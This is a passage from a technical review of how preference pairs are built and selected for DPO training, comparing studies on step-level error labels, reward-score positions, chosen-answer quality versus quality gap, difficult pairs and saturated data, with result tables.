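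If no continuation reaches a correct answer, a developer has no verified step to use as the chosen one, but the first error is still useful for training. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning by rewarding the correct steps before it and penalising the first wrong step, even when every attempt fails. For DPO, a developer could pair the wrong step with any step that the judge accepts, though the accepted step may not lead to a correct answer.

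A developer with neither an answer key nor a capable judge has to guess where the error is. A majority vote could replace the key, but the step values would then measure progress towards the model's most common answer, and a correct step that led to a different answer would look like the mistake. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that searches a tree of possible steps and relies on the model to evaluate its own work, so it probably misses the same kinds of errors as self-revision. Proofs and research reports have no short final answer to match, so a judge is the more realistic option for them.

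Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. With Setlur and colleagues' settings, a six-step solution needs 30 completions, so eight wrong solutions of that length for each of 8,000 problems need nearly two million. They estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs. The compute needed grows roughly with the square of a solution's length, because a longer solution has more points to test and more left to write after each.

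Once trained, a process reward model can score individual steps in many new solutions without further completions, but its training labels still depend on known final answers. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Xu, Mao and colleagues train one on automatically generated labels to avoid relying on people or GPT-4, and use its scores for every step instead of only the first error. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains one on 3,600 solutions, with labels that depend on at least eight completions per step.

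## How good the chosen answer and how bad the rejected one should be

However developers make preference pairs, they have to decide how good the chosen answers should be and how much worse the rejected ones should be. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that pairing the best and worst answers sampled for each prompt tends to work less well as the number of samples grows, even though it gives the best available chosen answer and the widest quality gap.

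### Pairing the best answer with the worst

Xiao and colleagues trained two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one that had been through ordinary SFT and one its makers had already tuned for chat. Each model answered each UltraFeedback prompt many times, and a reward model scored the answers. DPO then used the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The table shows how often the trained Llama chat model beat GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length.

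| Samples per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

All four results are well above the untrained model's 23.8%. (Another table in the paper gives 16.6% for the untrained model, but that number seems to come from a different model's row.) The Mistral chat model improved slightly with more samples, then declined, and the Llama SFT model's results varied with no clear trend.

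To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues treated each prompt's scores as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They picked the answers with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the lowest- and highest-scoring answers. These seven answers make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on each dataset. An answer at μ − 2σ is bad but not extreme, since four or five out of 200 samples would typically score lower.

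The next table gives win rates for the Llama chat model with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected answer | Highest-scoring answer chosen | Answer near μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3% | 49.6% (raw win rate); 48.4% corrected |
| Near μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a rejected answer near μ − 2σ, but those near μ − σ and μ did almost as well. The results don't separate these positions very clearly, because AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. They show more clearly that the lowest-scoring answer is a poor choice, as is one that scores nearly as high as the chosen answer.

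They blame overfitting for the poor results with the lowest-scoring answers. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss of the datasets they compared, but not the best model. They also argue that the score gap grows with the number of samples n, roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), until the loss provides almost no training signal. But DPO never uses the reward model's scores, so a wide score gap can only have this effect indirectly, if the policy learns such pairs quickly.

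The width of the gap also can't explain the results in the table. If the scores are symmetric around the mean, choosing the highest-scoring answer and rejecting one near μ − 2σ gives about the same gap as choosing one near μ + 2σ and rejecting the lowest. The first kind of pair gave a win rate of 49.1% and the second only 39.4%, so the lowest-scoring answers seem to be the problem. The worst of 400 answers may well be broken in some unusual way, and a model gains little from learning to avoid text it almost never writes.

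Their final recipe uses the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, though in a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2σ below the mean. The difference probably does no harm, since rejected answers near μ − σ also worked. With this recipe, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for the Llama chat model after 100.

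The gains are modest for the amount of sampling. The Llama chat model's best result with 200 samples was 48.2%, 3 points above its result with ordinary pairs from five samples. The SimPO paper had already reported 48.2% for the same model with plain DPO and five samples. The method needs no answer key, but it depends heavily on the reward model. On problems that the model being trained never solves, the highest-scoring of 200 answers may be the one that the reward model overrates most.

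### The argument for better chosen answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers matters far more than that of the rejected ones. They start from the formula that Blank and colleagues also derived, in which the target of DPO is the reference model's probability for each answer multiplied by (p_c/p_r)^(1/β). Here p_c and p_r are how often the answer occurs among the chosen and the rejected answers. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this target is exactly the distribution of the chosen answers. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a model to become much better than the answers it learns from.

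That conclusion depends on β. Suppose 60% of the chosen answers are correct, compared with 50% of the reference model's, and the two sets differ in no other way. With β = 1, the target of DPO is a model that is correct 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratios 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5 to the tenth power, and the target becomes about 98%. Training stops well short of that target, but the formula allows a model to do better than its chosen answers, as Geng and colleagues observed.

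Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't change the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data, assuming training can adjust each answer's probability separately. Under that assumption, wrong-over-wrong pairs could never teach a model to give correct answers. But a real language model uses the same weights for all its answers, which is why training on "No" over "Never" could make "Yes" more likely in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

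Their most useful result concerns rejected answers that the model writes during training. For any model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one. Pushing down the model's own answers as often as it writes them therefore has no effect on average. If β is small, all pairs have nearly equal weight, so the rejected half of the DPO gradient almost vanishes. What remains is SFT on the chosen answers, with a weak pull towards the reference model.

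Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO with freshly sampled rejected answers gave similar results in tests on two sets of prompts. On the larger set, DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT reached 35.8%. On four other benchmarks, their scores differed by less than a point.

The same equation implies that if the chosen answers come from the model itself, their half of the gradient vanishes at first, and the early learning comes entirely from the rejected answers. This was the case in Geng and colleagues' test of weak data, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's. When two other models write the answers, neither half has to vanish, so Pan and colleagues' result doesn't imply that the rejected answers are unimportant in that case.

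### Varying the quality and the gap

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt from existing datasets and Mistral models. A reward model ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of chosen and rejected answers and averaged each result over three runs. The table shows the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The last column gives the average score on GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

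| Chosen over rejected | Average score gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best over worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best over low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best over medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best over high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High over worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium over worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low over worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

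On AlpacaEval 2, every dataset with the best chosen answers beat every dataset without them, even when the quality gap between its chosen and rejected answers was much narrower. Results on the other four benchmarks were less clear. High-over-worst pairs did better than best-over-high pairs on all four, despite their poorer chosen answers, but best-over-high pairs had the higher average on a smaller set of 4,603 prompts.

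In Pan and colleagues' results, when the best answers were used as the chosen ones, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all rose slightly at each step as the rejected answers got worse. They nevertheless say that the quality of the rejected answers had no consistent effect.

They then built datasets that better separate the quality of the chosen answers from the gap in reward score between chosen and rejected answers. With the gap held at about 3.5 points, raising the average score of the chosen answers from −5.15 to −2.98 raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 24.3 to 33.0. With the chosen answers held fixed, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the result only from 31.6 to 33.0. In another test with fixed chosen answers, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it from 28.4 to 29.2. Across all these comparisons, raising the average score of the chosen answers by one point added 2.3 to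 4.0 points to the result, while widening the gap by one point added 0.3 to 0.9. Better chosen answers also helped more than a wider gap on MMLU and IFEval.

Adding a few of Tülu's own answers helped too. For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight answers from Tülu and kept the one with the highest score. If it beat the existing chosen answer, it became the new chosen answer and the old one became the rejected answer. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected answer. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2. Doing the same for 20% of the prompts brought no further gain. The AlpacaEval 2 gain was only about 2 points on a dataset with poorer chosen answers.

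### Does quality or the gap matter more?

Lee and colleagues summarise the delta learning hypothesis as the claim that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters, but their absolute quality does not. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. A difference in base models can't explain the conflict, because Geng and colleagues also used Tülu-3-8B-SFT for their main experiments.

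A better explanation is how good the chosen answers were compared with the model's own. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best UltraFeedback answers nearly tripled Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score, so the model had much to gain from imitating them. Geng and colleagues' hypothesis concerns chosen answers that the model gains nothing from imitating, so it can learn only from how they differ from the rejected ones.

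The range of gaps may also matter. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the benefit of widening the gap levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. If most of Pan and colleagues' pairs already had wider gaps than that, only improving the chosen answers could add much. The two groups scored answers on different scales, so we can't check this directly.

The answers also came from different sources. Pan and colleagues picked them from a mixed pool, while Geng and colleagues used a two-model design. In that design, changing the model that writes the chosen answers changes their quality, their style and the gap between chosen and rejected answers at once, so it is hard to tell which of these caused an improvement.

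Better chosen answers therefore usually help, but not always. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' comparison, answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch made Llama worse under DPO. When nobody can supply answers better than the model's own, a clear gap between the chosen and rejected answers is still useful. But very weak pairs can do harm. On Pan and colleagues' smaller prompt set, training on low-over-worst pairs, which had a gap of only about one point, cut Tülu's IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

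### Two meanings of a difficult pair

A narrow gap between the two answers can make a pair hard to learn from, but a model can also struggle with a pair whose gap is wide. Gao and colleagues, who improved DPO by removing difficult pairs, measure a pair's difficulty by how late in training the model starts to rank it correctly and keeps doing so. Checking this after every update takes a lot of compute, so they use the DPO loss on held-out pairs instead. They split the data in half, train a model on each half and compute its loss on the other half. They do this three times and average each pair's losses. Ranking the pairs by average loss closely matched the order in which the model learned them, with correlations above 0.92.

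Gao and colleagues then trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B, and from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B. Ordering the easy pairs by difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because they chose how much data to keep using the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The six extra training runs also took as much compute as three passes over the full dataset.

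*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair difficult if a judge gave its two answers nearly the same score. The scores come with the data, so this measure needs almost no computation, but it doesn't depend on the model being trained and so may not match what that model finds difficult. Answers rated 9 and 4 may be hard for a small model to tell apart if the fault is subtle, while answers rated 8 and 7.5 may be easy if the better answers in the data always end with a summary.

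Pang and colleagues confirmed that DPO did worse when trained on pairs with smaller rating gaps. They then tried MixDPO, which runs DPO on the pairs with wide gaps, from widest to narrowest, and finishes with SFT on the chosen answers from the remaining pairs. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Rating gap below which SFT replaces DPO | Pairs used for SFT | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
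|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| 1.0 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

With the lowest cutoff, using the difficult pairs for SFT also gave a better length-corrected win rate than discarding them. But the method is very sensitive to the cutoff, and a developer would have to find the right one by trial and error. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, was also lower than ordinary DPO's, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

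Both studies find that difficult pairs tend to make DPO worse, but they differ on whether to discard those pairs. Pang and colleagues' approach depends on the chosen answers being good enough to imitate. If both answers in a pair are wrong, removing the pair is safer.

Pang and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' method on Llama-3-8B. Its raw win rate was 30.4%, nearly double that of ordinary DPO, but its length-corrected win rate was 8.9%, slightly lower than ordinary DPO's. Much of its advantage in this test may therefore come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method tends to produce.

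The easiest pairs to learn don't necessarily produce the best models. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers had the lowest training loss, so they were apparently the easiest to learn, but pairs with a less extreme rejected answer produced better models.

### Selecting pairs by the quality of their reasoning

Lee and colleagues tested a way to select pairs for long mathematical reasoning. They began with 16,500 problems, using solutions by s1-32B as the chosen answers and solutions by s1-3B as the rejected ones. As in their other experiments, gpt-oss-120b rated every solution. It gave separate ratings for five qualities:

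- factuality, or whether the solution uses the values and conditions in the problem
- strategy coherence, or whether the overall plan suits the problem
- step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before
- computational precision, or freedom from slips in arithmetic and algebra
- signal-to-noise, or how little of the solution is repetition and digression

For each quality, Nemotron-8B was trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in that quality's rating. Training on 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500. On the harder maths benchmarks, for example, the full set gave 60% accuracy, and each set of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that. Even 1,000 pairs raised accuracy on those benchmarks by up to 2.3 points. Step coherence was the most consistently effective quality for selecting pairs.

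The results don't show that the model needs to learn step coherence itself. At 1,000 pairs, the selections by step coherence and by strategy coherence shared 87% of their pairs, so the resulting models probably couldn't have differed much. Lee and colleagues also report no test with 5,000 random pairs. Since more data brought little further benefit, a random sample might have done nearly as well.

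Selecting pairs this way shortens training but doesn't reduce the work of making them. The developer must still generate two solutions to each of the 16,500 problems and have a judge rate every solution. Lee and colleagues averaged five ratings per solution, which comes to 165,000 judgements even if each one covers all five qualities. Labelling the solutions needed no answer key, but the researchers had used one to select problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved both correctly and incorrectly.

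### Choosing among answers that are equally correct

Correctness can't rank answers that are all wrong or all right. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) studied "saturated" questions, which a model answers correctly in all eight attempts. Their main task was long sums, such as 381 − 706 − 602 + 383 but with more and larger numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model with no chat training.

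They ranked the correct answers in two ways. In the first, the model compared its own answers two at a time and scored each by its share of wins. The second used the model's average uncertainty about the next token, called entropy:

$$\bar H(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t(v) is the model's probability for token v at position t. The lowest-entropy answer became the chosen one, and the highest-entropy answer became the rejected one.

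Hiss and colleagues also trained on hard sums, which the model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. When making the DPO pairs, they left out sums that the model never solved, so each pair had a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one. They picked the answers at random for some pairs, and for the others they used the model's own verdicts to pick the best correct answer and the worst wrong one.

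The table gives two measures from 200 test questions. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@8 is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | Hard sums: pass@1 | Hard sums: pass@8 | Saturated sums: pass@1 | Saturated sums: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 51.5% | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| SFT on correct answers | 30.2% | 73.0% | 19.4% | 55.5% |
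| DPO, random right-over-wrong pairs | 29.6% | 60.5% | – | – |
| DPO, self-judged pairs | 34.9% | 62.0% | 14.0% | 52.8% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by entropy | – | – | 16.3% | 58.8% |

On the hard sums, self-judged pairs beat random ones by 5.4 points on pass@1, so the choice of correct and wrong answers for each pair mattered. DPO on the self-judged pairs also beat SFT on pass@1 but trailed it by 11 points on pass@8. SFT trains on all the correct answers equally, which probably preserves more variety. Variety matters when correct answers are scarce, because a model that solves fewer problems in eight attempts produces fewer correct answers for the next round of pairs.

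A loss that ranks all eight answers at once and includes SFT on the best one did better than both. With self-judged rankings, it reached 39.8% on pass@1 and 77.5% on pass@8 after training on the hard sums. Most of its benefit there seems to have come from SFT, since pass@1 fell to 6.7% without it.

The quality of the judge made a large difference on GSM8K. Hiss and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 2,302 questions that it always answered correctly. Its accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5% with pairs ranked by the much larger Qwen3-30B, to 71.2% with pairs ranked by entropy, and to 69.3% with pairs ranked by its own verdicts. With random labels, its accuracy was 67.7%. The small model's rankings had a weak negative correlation with the larger model's, averaging −0.20.

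These gains did not carry over to the chat version of the model, which already solved 84.3% of the test questions. The larger judge's pairs raised that by only 0.1 points, and pairs ranked by entropy lowered it to 82.1%. Chat training already makes a model more certain of its wording, so making it even more certain may not help much.

Training on noisy labels may also need a larger β. When Hiss and colleagues trained on easier saturated sums with self-judged pairs, the usual β of 0.1 cut pass@1 to 5.1%, about half the untrained model's score. A β of 5 gave 13.6%, still below SFT's 14.6%.

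The table below compares the six studies. "No" in the last column means that the researchers built and selected the pairs without ground truth.

| Study | Task | Source of answers | Comparison | Result | Answer key used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Instruction following | Model being trained | Different score positions for the chosen and rejected answers | Lowest-scoring answer made a poor rejected one | No |
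| Pan and colleagues | Chat, knowledge and maths | Mixed pool of models | Better chosen answers or a wider gap | Better chosen answers helped more, most clearly in chat | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Instruction following | Existing preference datasets | All pairs or only those the model learns easily | Easy pairs did better | No |
| Pang and colleagues | Instruction following | Existing preference datasets | DPO or SFT on pairs with close ratings | SFT did better on AlpacaEval 2 with a low cutoff | No |
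| Lee and colleagues | Maths and science | s1-32B over s1-3B | 5,000 selected pairs or all 16,500 | About equal | Only to select the problems |
| Hiss and colleagues | Hard sums | Model being trained | Self-judged or random right-over-wrong pairs, and SFT | Self-judged pairs had the best pass@1 of the three, SFT the best pass@8 | Yes |
| Hiss and colleagues | GSM8K questions the model always solves | Model being trained | Rankings by a larger model, entropy or the model itself | Larger model's rankings did best | Yes |
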